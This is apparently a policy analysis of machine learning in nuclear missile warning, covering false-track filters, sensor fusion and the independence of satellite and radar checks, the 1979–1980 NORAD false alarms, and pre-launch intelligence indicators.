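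After several detections along a plausible path, the software starts a track. A standard method, the Kalman filter, predicts where the object should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. In its simplest form,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}})$$

where $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured one, and $K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the measurement is more trustworthy than the prediction. The difference in brackets is the residual. If residuals stay large, the object is not moving as the software assumes.

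Once a missile's engine stops above the atmosphere, almost nothing but gravity affects its path, so its position and velocity at that point determine where it will land. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, misjudging that speed by one metre a second moves the predicted impact by about six kilometres. Machine learning can add little to this prediction, because the physics is known and the error comes from the measurements.

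AI could help more with deciding which objects matter, since powerful radars also detect harmless objects such as satellites and debris. A contract listing on Inknowvation describes a $1.5 million project in which the company TSC is developing machine learning to screen out such objects for missile-defence radars. In the first phase, TSC demonstrated its method on "a surrogate problem" rather than the real task.

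Telling warheads from decoys in space is hard because gravity accelerates all objects equally, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. Radar software has to use differences in size, shape, spin and wobble until the atmosphere slows the lighter objects, shortly before impact. A learned classifier can look for patterns in how the echo varies, but radar signatures of real warheads are secret, so open research relies largely on simulated echoes. An enemy also chooses what the decoys look like. In attack assessment, a few missiles with many decoys could look like a much larger attack.

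### What open experiments measure

Researchers usually score infrared detectors on the share of real targets they find and the share of pixels they wrongly flag. Even a small share of wrongly flagged pixels can produce many false detections. At ten per million, a 512-by-512-pixel image would average between two and three. At one image a second, that is more than 9,000 an hour, while Turner's hypothetical counter could tolerate about 20. Software that links frames would remove many of these false detections, but a score on single images doesn't show how many.

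Huang and colleagues report strong detection and few false alarms on the image sequences they tested. However, *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a thousand papers, concluded that no algorithm handles all the main difficulties at once. It also found no single large, realistic dataset with accurate labels. Many popular datasets have little to do with missiles.

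| Dataset | Contents | How it differs from missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| IRSTD-1K | 1,000 real images of drones, people, vehicles and boats | Over a third of the targets cover more than 40 pixels |
| IRSTD-Real | 1,200 images of aircraft and vehicles | No missile plumes |
| NUDT-MIRSDT | Image sequences with very faint moving targets | Tests faintness, but not recognition of missile types |
| IRSatVideo-LEO | 91,021 frames of satellite video | Simulated satellite motion, targets and paths |
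| IR-SatDense | 2,154 satellite backgrounds with crowded targets | Crowded like a mass attack, but not a recording of one |

*SWAN* (2025) developed its network alongside the IRSTD-Real dataset, while *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) used the NUDT-MIRSDT dataset because targets in most other datasets stand out clearly. Tests like these are useful for comparing two methods on the same images, but they are not enough to estimate how often either method would mistake a fire in Siberia for a launch. Counting such rare errors requires months of uneventful footage, which none of the datasets contains.

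### Northrop Grumman's false-track filter

The best-documented American experiment used real warning data. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Space Force crews were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Northrop Grumman was building software for the infrared satellites' ground system that would use dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, to label each track real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, the method removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event. (On its *Ground Systems* page, Northrop Grumman gives 70 percent.)

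The American starting figures are hard to reconcile. Together they imply only five or six real events a month, while Li and colleagues cite 403 missile events in 2014, or about 34 a month, among more than 8,000 infrared events (about one in 20). The American figures probably count different things, perhaps raw tracks in one case and tracks that reached an operator in the other.

If the ratio of 1,200 to 1 is right, cutting false alarms by 80 percent would leave 240 for every real event. That would save operators a lot of work, but any remaining track would still almost certainly be false.

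The perfect record on real events is more reassuring the more of them the trial contained, but Sodders does not report the number. If real tracks were as rare as in daily operations, there were only about 83. With no misses in 83 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With no misses in 50,000, the upper limit would be 0.006 percent. Missiles in an attack are also not independent cases, because if the software misreads one missile of a new type, it will probably misread all of them.

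The software can either remove doubtful tracks or only label them. Sodders describes showing operators fewer false events. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence publication, in 2024 that the software would still present a doubtful track to the operator for a decision. Labelling is safer because the operator can still recognise a missile that the software has misjudged, but it saves less work.

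The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but neither the service nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced its acceptance. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still discussed what the technology could do "if successful".

Machine learning may also have reached warning crews through FORGE. In September 2025, a squadron in Colorado accepted the part of FORGE that processes satellite data, according to Space Operations Command, which runs the Space Force's missile-warning units. The developer, SciTec (2025), says this software uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" to detect fainter threats sooner and track them for longer. This is the strongest public evidence of machine learning in operational American missile warning, although it comes from the company selling the product. Space Operations Command's announcement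 mentions accuracy and speed but not machine learning, and neither source gives error rates. SciTec's claim is limited to detecting and tracking missiles, and doesn't cover judging whether a launch is an attack or FORGE's command-and-control software. *Firefly's SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026) reported that SciTec had added infrared data from geosynchronous orbit to FORGE by October 2026.

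Greater sensitivity makes the filtering problem worse. In a sponsored interview with Breaking Defense (2024), SciTec's president, David Simenc, said the newer satellites produce "more detections, more tracks, more false alarms". Stengel made the same point about sensors in general. A system built to find fainter missiles therefore needs a better false-track filter to keep the operators' workload from rising.

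### Chinese work on false alarms

Li and colleagues give the fullest public account of what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites. High clouds of ice crystals, snow, desert and calm sea can all reflect sunlight straight at the satellite, and forest fires and factories give off heat. Sunlight reflected from another spacecraft is especially hard to distinguish from a launch, because the spacecraft's motion can resemble a missile's. They also cite a false alarm in December 1990, when an American satellite system reported a B-52 bomber as a missile hours before Iraq launched Scud missiles.

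Li and colleagues propose a library of false targets, built from maps of hot spots and reflective ground, weather-satellite data and predicted satellite orbits. A classifier trained on the library would check each detection that crosses the alarm threshold and alert the operator if it looked false. Using outside data is a good idea because an orbit prediction can explain a glint when further study of the image cannot. But a missile launched from beside a known hot spot might also match the library. Li and colleagues offer no test results, and it is unknown whether China's satellites use anything similar.

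Chinese researchers tend to look for technical remedies of this kind. Richter and Tom found few proposals for new procedures or political safeguards against false alarms. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The writers worried mainly about missed detections, an emphasis American analysts did not share. If the designers of China's warning software also worry most about missed detections, they would set its thresholds lower and accept more false alarms.

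### No one has recorded a mass attack

The main weakness of learned classifiers in this field is that there has never been a nuclear missile attack to train them on. Developers have recordings of missile tests, space launches and shorter-range missiles fired in wars, and they can simulate the rest. Most ICBM tests launch one missile from a familiar site, often with advance notice. A classifier trained on these tests may learn to rely on the launch site or the timing, and nobody would notice until a missile came from somewhere else. Satellite operators have a similar problem with collisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025) explains that collision-avoidance software still uses conventional algorithms, mainly because there is too little data on which close approaches would have ended in a crash.

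Training on peacetime data also builds in the assumption that real missiles are rare. Suppose a track's features are 100 times as likely to come from a missile as from a false source. In peacetime, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the chance that the track is real is only about 8 percent. During an attack in which half of all tracks are real, the same features would put that chance at about 99 percent. A classifier that still used the peacetime rate would score real missiles too low during an attack, and a filter that hides low-scoring tracks might hide them. An operator can't fix this simply by raising the assumed rate of missiles, because that would also raise the score of every glint and fire.

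Simulation can supply the missing salvos, but a simulator's developers have to assume how bright the missiles are, how they fly and when they launch. A classifier trained on the simulated data learns those assumptions. Stengel said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear, but this doesn't help with a weapon that first appears in an attack.

Unfamiliar inputs need not produce a doubtful answer. A typical classifier gives each category a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

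$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to 100 percent across the categories the developers chose. If those are "known missile", "space launch" and "false track", a new kind of missile has to fall into one of them. A category gets 99.3 percent if its raw score is five points higher than one rival's and the other rival's score is negligible. The formula doesn't measure whether the track resembles anything in the training data, so a missile on an unusually low path, or sunlight at an angle missing from the archive, can get a confident wrong label. Sunlight reflected from high cloud caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to tune that on examples too.

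### Cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders

Missile-warning crews are most confident about tracking ballistic missiles, the threat their equipment was built for. In AFA's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025), Colonel Ernest Schmitt, who commanded the Space Force's missile-warning unit, called the unit "very, very good" at this. For hypersonic weapons, crews were using new tactics and software changes to adapt systems designed for other purposes.

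In one calculation for a sensor in geosynchronous orbit, a fast SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft gives off 100,000 times less infrared than an ICBM plume, yet the sensor would still detect it 99.9 percent of the time against a clean background. A civilian jet is ten times fainter than the SR-71 and would be practically invisible. Many cruise missiles use small jet engines, so they are probably near the faint end of this range. A glider's booster rocket is bright, but after it burns out the satellite can track only the heat of the glider's skin. A sensor good enough to do that will also detect more aircraft, which makes missiles harder to recognise.

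Radar detects these weapons late because they fly low. A ground radar can see an ICBM at an altitude of 1,200 kilometres from about 4,100 kilometres away, but a glider at 50 kilometres from only 800 kilometres away and a cruise missile at 50 metres from about 25 kilometres away. These distances ignore the slight bending of radar waves. A glider travelling at 3 kilometres a second would cover those 800 kilometres in less than four and a half minutes.

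Gliders can also turn, so the radar computer can't predict a single impact point from position and velocity. It can only map the area the glider could still reach. Engineers can make the tracking software accept sharper turns, but it will then be more likely to join detections from two different objects into one track. Machine learning might recognise typical manoeuvres early, if there were enough recorded flights to learn from.

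The United States is responding with better sensors, placed closer to the target. ASDNews' *NGC Boosts Missile Warning with Next Gen Polar Infrared Sensor Delivery* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman has delivered an infrared sensor for the new polar satellites, and that it should detect faint heat from hypersonic weapons. The satellites in low orbit may take longer than planned. The title of *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, urges the Space Development Agency to be "more realistic and transparent" about the risks to delivery.

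### Signs that the software is wrong

A false track often shows physically impossible motion before anyone can explain what caused it. If the measured positions repeatedly differ from the predictions by more than the stated margin of error, the object is probably not the missile it is labelled as. The label may also switch between types from one update to the next while the confidence stays high. A reflection of sunlight should appear where the positions of the Sun, satellite and cloud predict, and drift with the Sun instead of accelerating like a rocket.

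False tracks caused by an equipment fault may all come from one patch of a detector, or from one satellite while another watching the same area records nothing. Li and colleagues recount that in June 1980 a failed computer chip made the number of missiles on American warning displays change at random. Agahi suggests using AI to watch for odd sensor readings of this kind.

A missed attack is harder to notice than a false alarm because the screen looks normal. The evidence is in the tracks the software has rejected, so operators need a running count of them by region. A sudden cluster of rejections over a missile field is worth checking even if every track has a low score. Operators can also watch for routine events, because if a scheduled space launch or a known gas flare fails to appear, the system may have stopped detecting missiles too.

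## Combining satellite and radar reports without losing the independent check

A satellite track and a radar track corroborate each other only if they describe the same object and are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Sensor fusion merges them into a single track, classification or probability. This can reveal fainter missiles and confirm real ones sooner, but it can also remove the independence that dual phenomenology relies on, sometimes without anyone noticing.

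Saltini and colleagues say the main American warning system, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, already uses automated algorithms to fuse sensor feeds and characterise the threat. They also expect AI to reduce false alarms and speed up confirmation, but they infer this from official documents. Their source for the speed and efficiency of AI fusion is a study of faults in electricity-grid equipment.

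### Three levels of fusion

Software can merge the sensors' raw data, the features that each sensor's software extracts, or the separate verdicts at the end.

Merging raw data is the most sensitive method. Suppose two infrared satellites watch the same area, and a faint target gives each a signal four times as strong as its noise. If engineers set the threshold so that noise crosses it once in a million tries, one satellite alone detects the target 23 percent of the time. If the software lines up the two images and adds them, the signal doubles while the random noise grows by a factor of 1.4. Detection rises to 82 percent at the same false alarm rate.

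Separate verdicts can achieve much of that gain. Each satellite could use a looser threshold, which noise crosses once in a thousand tries, and the system could require both to report. Noise would still produce a joint report only once in a million tries, and the pair would detect the target 67 percent of the time. The remaining difference matters for gliders and cruise missiles but hardly for an ICBM plume, which is bright enough for one satellite to detect easily.

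Software can't add infrared images and radar echoes directly, because they measure different things. To combine them, it would have to assume a flight path, calculate how well both sets of data fit it, and repeat this for many paths. Merging raw data is therefore easiest between sensors of the same kind. Two infrared satellites count as one kind of sensor under dual phenomenology, so adding their images does not weaken the rule.

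In feature-level fusion, each sensor's software first reduces its data to a short list of measurements. The satellite might supply burn time and brightness, and the radar might supply speed, size and wobble. A classifier then processes all the measurements together, so it can use relationships between the sensors. For example, the burn time limits how fast the missile should be moving when radar picks it up.

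The drawback is that the classifier produces a single score. An officer who sees a score of 99 percent can't tell from it whether it rests on strong evidence from both sensors or almost entirely on the satellite. Engineers can check by running the classifier again without the radar measurements. If the score barely changes, the radar has confirmed very little.

With verdict-level fusion, each sensor has its own chain of analysis, and a formula or rule combines the conclusions. An officer can see that the satellite chain reported a missile and the radar chain did not. But each chain discards anything below its threshold, so the system may lose two weak signals that would have been convincing together.

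| Level | Speed and sensitivity | Traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Best for faint targets, but needs the most communication and computing | Poor, unless the system also keeps each sensor's original data |
| Features | Uses relationships between sensors and can score incomplete data early | One score, which engineers must recalculate without each sensor to explain |
| Verdicts | Loses evidence below each threshold and waits for both chains to finish | Good, if each verdict keeps its source label |

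At any level, fusion can shorten the processing of radar data, but not the wait for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon.

### Matching reports to the same object

Before combining two reports, the software has to decide whether they concern the same missile. It uses the satellite track to predict where the missile should be when radar first detects it, then compares the prediction with the radar's measurement. In one dimension, the test is

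$$d = \frac{|x_{\text{sat}} - x_{\text{radar}}|}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{sat}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{radar}}^2}}$$

where each $x$ is a position and each $\sigma$ is its typical error. Suppose the satellite's prediction has an error of 30 kilometres and the radar's measurement an error of 1 kilometre. If the positions are 45 kilometres apart, $d$ is 1.5, which is an ordinary discrepancy. At 150 kilometres, $d$ is 5, and the reports almost certainly describe different objects. Real systems apply the same idea to position and velocity in three dimensions.

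Matching is harder in a large attack. Ten satellite tracks and ten radar tracks can pair up in about 3.6 million ways, and the software looks for the set of pairs with the smallest total discrepancy. Officers will still know that an attack is under way if the software swaps two missiles from the same field, but if it fails to match some tracks, it may count one missile twice and make the attack look larger.

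The more dangerous mistake is to match a false satellite detection with a real but harmless object on radar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how a radar picked up a spent rocket body falling out of orbit in October 1979 and generated a false launch and impact report. If a satellite had mistaken sunlight glinting off a cloud for a launch in roughly the right place a few minutes earlier, loose matching rules could have treated the two reports as one confirmed missile.

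### How much a second report adds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after each report arrives. With $S$ for a satellite report and $R$ for a radar report, the odds of an attack are

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid S,R)}{P(\text{no attack} \mid S,R)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} \times \frac{P(S \mid \text{attack})}{P(S \mid \text{no attack})} \times \frac{P(R \mid S, \text{attack})}{P(R \mid S, \text{no attack})}$$

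The last fraction measures what the radar adds by comparing the chance of a radar report in a real attack with the chance of one when the satellite has already given a false alarm. If the sensors are independent, a false alarm from the satellite does not make one from the radar more likely.

The rates in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose real attacks come once in 1,000 years on average, and each sensor detects 99 percent of them but also falsely reports a mass attack once a year.

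A report from one sensor alone is then almost certainly false. Real attacks produce an average of 0.00099 such reports a year and errors produce one a year, so the chance that a given report comes from a real attack is about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose both sensors report within 10 minutes of each other. Either could come first, so independent errors coincide at a rate of

$$2 \times 1 \times 1 \times \frac{10 \text{ minutes}}{1 \text{ year}} \approx 0.000038 \text{ a year}$$

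or about once in 26,000 years. Real attacks produce pairs of reports at a rate of $0.001 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.00098$ a year. The chance that a pair means a real attack is therefore

$$\frac{0.00098}{0.00098 + 0.000038} \approx 96\%$$

The exact window has little effect on the result. Radar detects an ICBM well after the satellite does, so a real system might need a 15-minute window, which would lower the result to just under 95 percent. However, requiring both reports raises the share of missed attacks from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

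### Shared-cause error

The 96 percent figure holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If 1 percent of the satellite's false alarms also appear in the radar channel because of a shared cause, that adds 0.01 false pairs a year, about 260 times as many as chance produces. The probability of a real attack then falls to about 9 percent.

| Satellite false alarms that also appear in the radar channel | Chance that a pair of reports means an attack |
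|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 96% |
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |

If the two reports are independent, the radar report multiplies the odds of an attack by about 26,000. With a 1 percent shared cause, it multiplies them by only 99, however good the radar is, but a fusion program that assumed independence would still display a 96 percent probability of attack. Stricter matching doesn't help much, because a fault that copies one track into both channels produces two tracks that match perfectly.

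Nobody could measure the shared fraction accurately from experience. If the satellite gave one false alarm a year for 50 years and none appeared on radar, the true fraction could still be as high as 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 6 percent, when both systems reported an attack, it would be real less than 2 percent of the time. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes in the design.

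Two sensors might share a computer, a clock, a communications link or a piece of software. If developers train both the satellite classifier and the radar classifier on attacks from the same simulator, both may learn the simulator's errors. An enemy might also deceive both sensors at once.

Fusion can itself create a shared cause. Suppose a satellite alert tells the radar where to look, and the radar software uses a lower detection threshold there to find the missile sooner. This helps if the alert is real, but if it is false, the lower threshold makes the radar more likely to confirm it by mistake. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a false confirmation would cut the probability in the example from 96 to 49 percent.

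The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a week when leaders put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, a report from a single sensor would raise it to about 34 percent. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled false alarms as random events and assumed that the United States and Russia require both satellite and radar evidence in calm periods but may accept one kind in a crisis. They acknowledge that the real policies are uncertain. If their assumption is right, the independent check is weakest in a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm.

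### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At the time, the infrared satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which controlled US bombers and ICBMs), the Pentagon's war room and a backup in Maryland. The other radars reported only to NORAD. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three posts, so according to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers had two separate displays of a submarine attack.

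On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a test appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working and showed no missiles or launches. Because officials at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had direct sensor data, they noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute.

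Brown wrote that a conference of officers judged the attack false within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive instead describes attack-simulation software that was being used to test NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that testers could not reproduce the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible,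 a very confident claim given that the fault was unexplained. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million, as GAO reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

The 1980 alarms began in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. NORAD continuously tested its links to the other command posts by sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Investigators concluded that a faulty chip had started replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

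*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's account to Carter, reports that Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May, and that the backup command post's display showed 9,000 at nearly the same time. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200, and within two minutes the command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display also showed 200 missiles, and it later showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly landed. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed any of these missiles.

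Hart and Goldwater found that officers recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Yet the alert on 3 June lasted 33 minutes. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) found that NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything about three minutes after the first false display. Twenty-one minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless raised the conference to a higher level, and a Pacific Command aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but Podvig considers that explanation far too generous.

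The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software change meant to catch the error failed, and Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again. Podvig notes that random 2s do not quite explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or a display of six on 6 June. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

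NORAD then changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts. It also installed software to check that each outgoing message matched the original data. Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert crews at any indication of attack, but under most conditions the officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first.

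In both years, the fault was downstream of the sensors. An officer who saw only NORAD's output could not have told one broken component from satellite and radar evidence of an attack. The direct feeds from the sensors let officers tell them apart. Those feeds would not have been enough if the satellite itself had been wrong, as in the Soviet alarm of 1983, when officers needed a different kind of sensor to show the error.

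It also helped that the sensors were quiet. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, warned that officers might have reacted more strongly if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Hart and Goldwater reported that sensor detections and adjustments led to 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly seven a day. If these occurred at random, the chance of at least one within 10 minutes of a given computer fault was roughly 9 percent. Most of the events behind them would have looked nothing like a mass attack, but the sensor displays would sometimes have shown something during a fault.

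### The case for fusion

The 1979 and 1980 alarms also support fusion, because a good program treats the lack of a detection as evidence against an attack. In the worked example, a working sensor misses only 1 percent of attacks, so if a display shows an attack but two independent sensors detect nothing, the odds of an attack should fall by a factor of about 10,000. A program at Strategic Air Command could have made that comparison in seconds, provided it received the sensor data directly and not through NORAD's faulty equipment.

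Fusion also reduces the effect of noise, as the two-satellite example shows, and makes tracks more accurate. The satellite detects where a missile was launched, and a radar can correct the satellite's rough estimate of the flight path. Better tracks help officers judge whether missiles are heading for silos, cities or empty ocean.

Under a strict two-sensor rule, nobody could confirm a real attack while either the satellites or the radars were down. If each worked 95 percent of the time, with independent failures, that would be about 36 days a year. A fused system can keep working with the remaining sensors and show a wider margin of error. That ability would matter even more in a war, since Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors early on.

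Fusing the reports could also save valuable time. A radar normally needs several detections before its software starts a track. If one or two faint echoes appear exactly where the satellite track predicts, a fused system could identify the missile before the radar alone would report it. In Blair's timeline, the president may have only two minutes left after radar confirmation, so 20 or 30 seconds would be a noticeable gain.

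Requiring two separate confirmations may be unrealistic for some weapons. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off little infrared, which makes the rule hard to apply to them. Merging several weak signals may be the only way to detect such weapons in time, but that is a better argument for using fusion in air defence than for justifying a nuclear launch with it.

### The argument about China

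Richter and Tom, students at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that fusion is undermining whatever dual phenomenology practice China may have. To apply dual phenomenology, a command centre has to know which type of sensor produced each detection, and a fused assessment can obscure that. Officers with only minutes to decide may then rely on one high-confidence answer instead of checking whether two separate systems agree.

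Researchers at military units linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang proposed using data from several sensors to make missile recognition faster and more automatic. In papers from 2017 and 2018, other researchers with military affiliations used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' data on a missile's characteristics into one output, a method called feature-level fusion. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

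Richter and Tom connect this research to a wider emphasis on speed. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response as essential and barely mentions false alarms. They also point to praise for the head of a missile-force research office who had removed security measures that slowed command and control.

They are careful about what this proves. They accept that fusing data does not necessarily mean China lacks a dual phenomenology rule, and that its satellites and radars make such a rule possible. They also cite a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used the 1980 and 1983 false alarms to argue against automated retaliation. They name three kinds of evidence that would point towards an independent check:

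- Fused results only advise or support officers, and do not form the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor, an arrangement they call "dual algorithms".
- Chinese leaders talk more about the risk of false alarms in early warning.

They find few of these in Chinese military journals and discussions. That is fairly weak evidence of what Chinese officers would do, because engineers publish algorithms much more readily than armed forces publish launch procedures. The United States is also seeking more powerful fusion software while keeping its two-sensor rule. A classifier that recognises missile types could also serve missile defence without informing a decision to launch.

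Their point about traceability is stronger, and it applies to any country. A command could formally keep a two-sensor rule while showing officers "satellite" and "radar" screens that both draw on the same fused track. The "big data platform" from Nanjing might avoid this, since it reportedly collects finished alerts and tracks from existing systems. Officers could still tell the satellite reports from the radar reports if the platform keeps their labels, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether it does.

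### Keeping both

One way to use fusion and keep the independent check is to run three assessments in parallel: one from satellites alone, one from radars alone and one from all sources together. Officers would treat an attack as confirmed only if the satellite and radar assessments both supported it. The fused assessment would be advisory. Officers could use it to sort tracks, improve impact predictions and spot disagreements, but a high fused score could not replace a missing sensor report.

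Engineers could still merge raw data within each sensor type. Combining images from two infrared satellites would improve the satellite assessment without making it depend on radar. The system would then combine only the satellite and radar verdicts.

The satellite and radar assessments would have to stay separate all the way to the officer's screen. In 1980, a single faulty component that formatted messages produced false attack warnings on several displays. Ideally, the two assessments would use different computers, communication links and training data, and different teams would write their software. That would reduce the risk of shared mistakes but not eliminate it, because two teams that share a wrong assumption about how an enemy would attack may build the same blind spot into both programs.

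Information can also leak between the two chains. If a radar site adjusted its track to match the fused track and sent the result back as a radar report, the system would count the satellite's evidence twice. Provenance labels let the software detect this and discard the duplicate. If a satellite alert tells a radar where to look, the radar's report should record whether the echo would have passed the normal threshold without that help.

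The twin displays of 1980 put part of this design into service, using software with hand-written rules. The closest public equivalent for AI is only a proposal. DIU would require its planned synthesis engine to attach reasoning and provenance to each output, but not to produce a separate assessment for each type of sensor.

Separate assessments would also help when officers call another command post for advice. Podvig asks what would happen if the false numbers of 1980 had been an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not resolve the doubt if its officers did not know how the system had produced the assessment. With separate satellite and radar assessments, they could at least report what each had detected.

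The hardest case for this design is a real attack that destroys one type of sensor. If the radars stop reporting a few minutes after a satellite alert, an enemy may have hit them, or a communications fault may have cut them off. Planners have to decide in advance whether the fused assessment can then count as confirmation. If it can, a communications fault could remove the independent check, but otherwise an attacker could prevent confirmation by striking the radars first.

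## Adding cyber and other intelligence to get warning before a launch

Launch warning leaves a president only minutes, however well a computer combines satellite and radar reports. Evidence that an enemy is preparing to fire could add hours or days, which is the main reason to include imagery, intercepted signals and cyber intelligence. But this evidence is harder to interpret. Radar can confirm that a missile is in flight, while analysts have to infer launch preparations from activity that usually has another explanation.

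### From a parked car to an alert

Analysts start with indicators, which are observable events that should become more likely if an attack is coming. In July 2021, General VanHerck, who led NORAD and US Northern Command, told reporters about software that learned the average number of cars in a particular parking lot and raised an alert when the count changed by more than a set amount. Analysts could then point a satellite at the site for a closer look (Military Online, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). In an interview with the Defense Writers Group (2022), he extended the idea to vehicles at command posts and weapons moving out of storage towards bombers, and said the same approach could work for ICBMs.

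The simplest test for an unusual count is

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $x$ is today's count, $\mu$ is the usual count and $\sigma$ is its typical variation. If a lot usually holds 40 cars, give or take 6, then 58 cars gives a $z$ of 3. If the counts followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce one that high about once in two years. Real counts are less tidy, because a conference or an inspection can fill the lot. Machine learning can allow for weekdays, holidays and seasons, and can track thousands of sites at once. But, as with launches, there are no records of the real thing to train it on.

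Each of the usual indicators has an innocent or defensive explanation, and an attacker could avoid each of them.

| Indicator | Other explanation | Attack that might not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile launchers leave their garrison | Training, or protecting them in a crisis | Missiles fired from silos |
| More submarines sail than usual | An exercise, or leaving a vulnerable port | Missiles from submarines already on patrol |
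| Weapons move from storage to bombers | A loading drill | A strike without bombers |
| Military radio traffic rises, changes or stops | An exercise or new equipment | Orders sent by cable or courier |
| Intruders enter warning or command networks | Spying | Use of access gained years earlier |

Silos are the biggest gap in warning before a launch. A solid-fuelled missile in a silo is normally ready to fire within minutes, so a government could launch a surprise attack without moving anything first. A lack of warning signs is therefore only weak evidence that no attack is coming.

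There is good public evidence that AI speeds up searching images. Marcum and colleagues (2017), at the University of Missouri, used neural networks to help search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. The search took 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours for people working by eye, and was about as accurate. But these were fixed sites with a distinctive layout, which are much easier to find than a truck under trees. The experiment also did not test whether software can determine why something has moved.

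### What cyber intelligence can contribute

Cyber intelligence could help most with judging intent. A satellite can photograph launchers leaving their base, but a stolen copy of their orders might reveal that they are going on a ten-day exercise. Routine files can help too, because an army preparing for war has to order fuel and cancel leave. Software could search far more of this text than analysts can read.

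Such access has limits. Armed forces write plans for many attacks they do not intend to carry out, so a stolen plan is weaker evidence than a stolen order. The target may change its passwords or equipment, cutting off access and leaving analysts unsure whether the change was routine maintenance or a security measure before an attack. Agencies are also reluctant to share material that could expose how they got it. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that overly restrictive classification significantly hinders data sharing within the US military.

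Intrusions into a country's own networks are the other kind of cyber evidence. Someone planning a nuclear strike would have good reason to break into the victim's warning or command systems, perhaps to disable them. But a government that feared an attack might break into the same systems to find out whether one was coming. Both intruders would steal passwords, map the network and leave a hidden way back in. An intruder who can copy files can often delete them too, so even a complete technical analysis may not reveal the intruder's purpose. Ben Buchanan describes this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). James Acton, in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), applies it to networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, where spying for a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one.

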